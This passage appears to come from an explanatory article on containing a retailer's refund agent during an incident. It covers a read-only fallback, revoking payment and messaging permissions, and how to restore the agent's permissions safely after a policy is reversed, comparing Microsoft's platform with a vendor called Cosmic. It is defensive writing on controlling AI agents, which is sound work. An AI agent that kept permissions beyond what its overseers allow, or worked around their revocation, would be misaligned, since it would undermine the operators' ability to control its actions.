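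**A read-only fallback** lets the agent keep answering questions about orders while employees handle payments. It also involves no delay, because the retailer can revoke the payment permission immediately. It works well against fraudulent refunds but poorly against bad data, because the agent can still give wrong answers, as the home assistant did. If the retailer suspects a leak, it should also remove the agent's access to confidential files and its ability to send messages.

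When an administrator reverses a policy, Microsoft's platform can restart the flows it recently suspended, whereas Cosmic's customers had to switch their agents back themselves. Restarting the refund agent automatically is safe only if the system first checks what happened in the meantime. Employees may already have paid some of the waiting refunds by hand, and some approvals may have lapsed. The system should also record why it withdrew each permission. If the retailer suspended payments because of both the suspicious claims and a stolen credential, clearing the claims alone should not restore the agent's payment permission.
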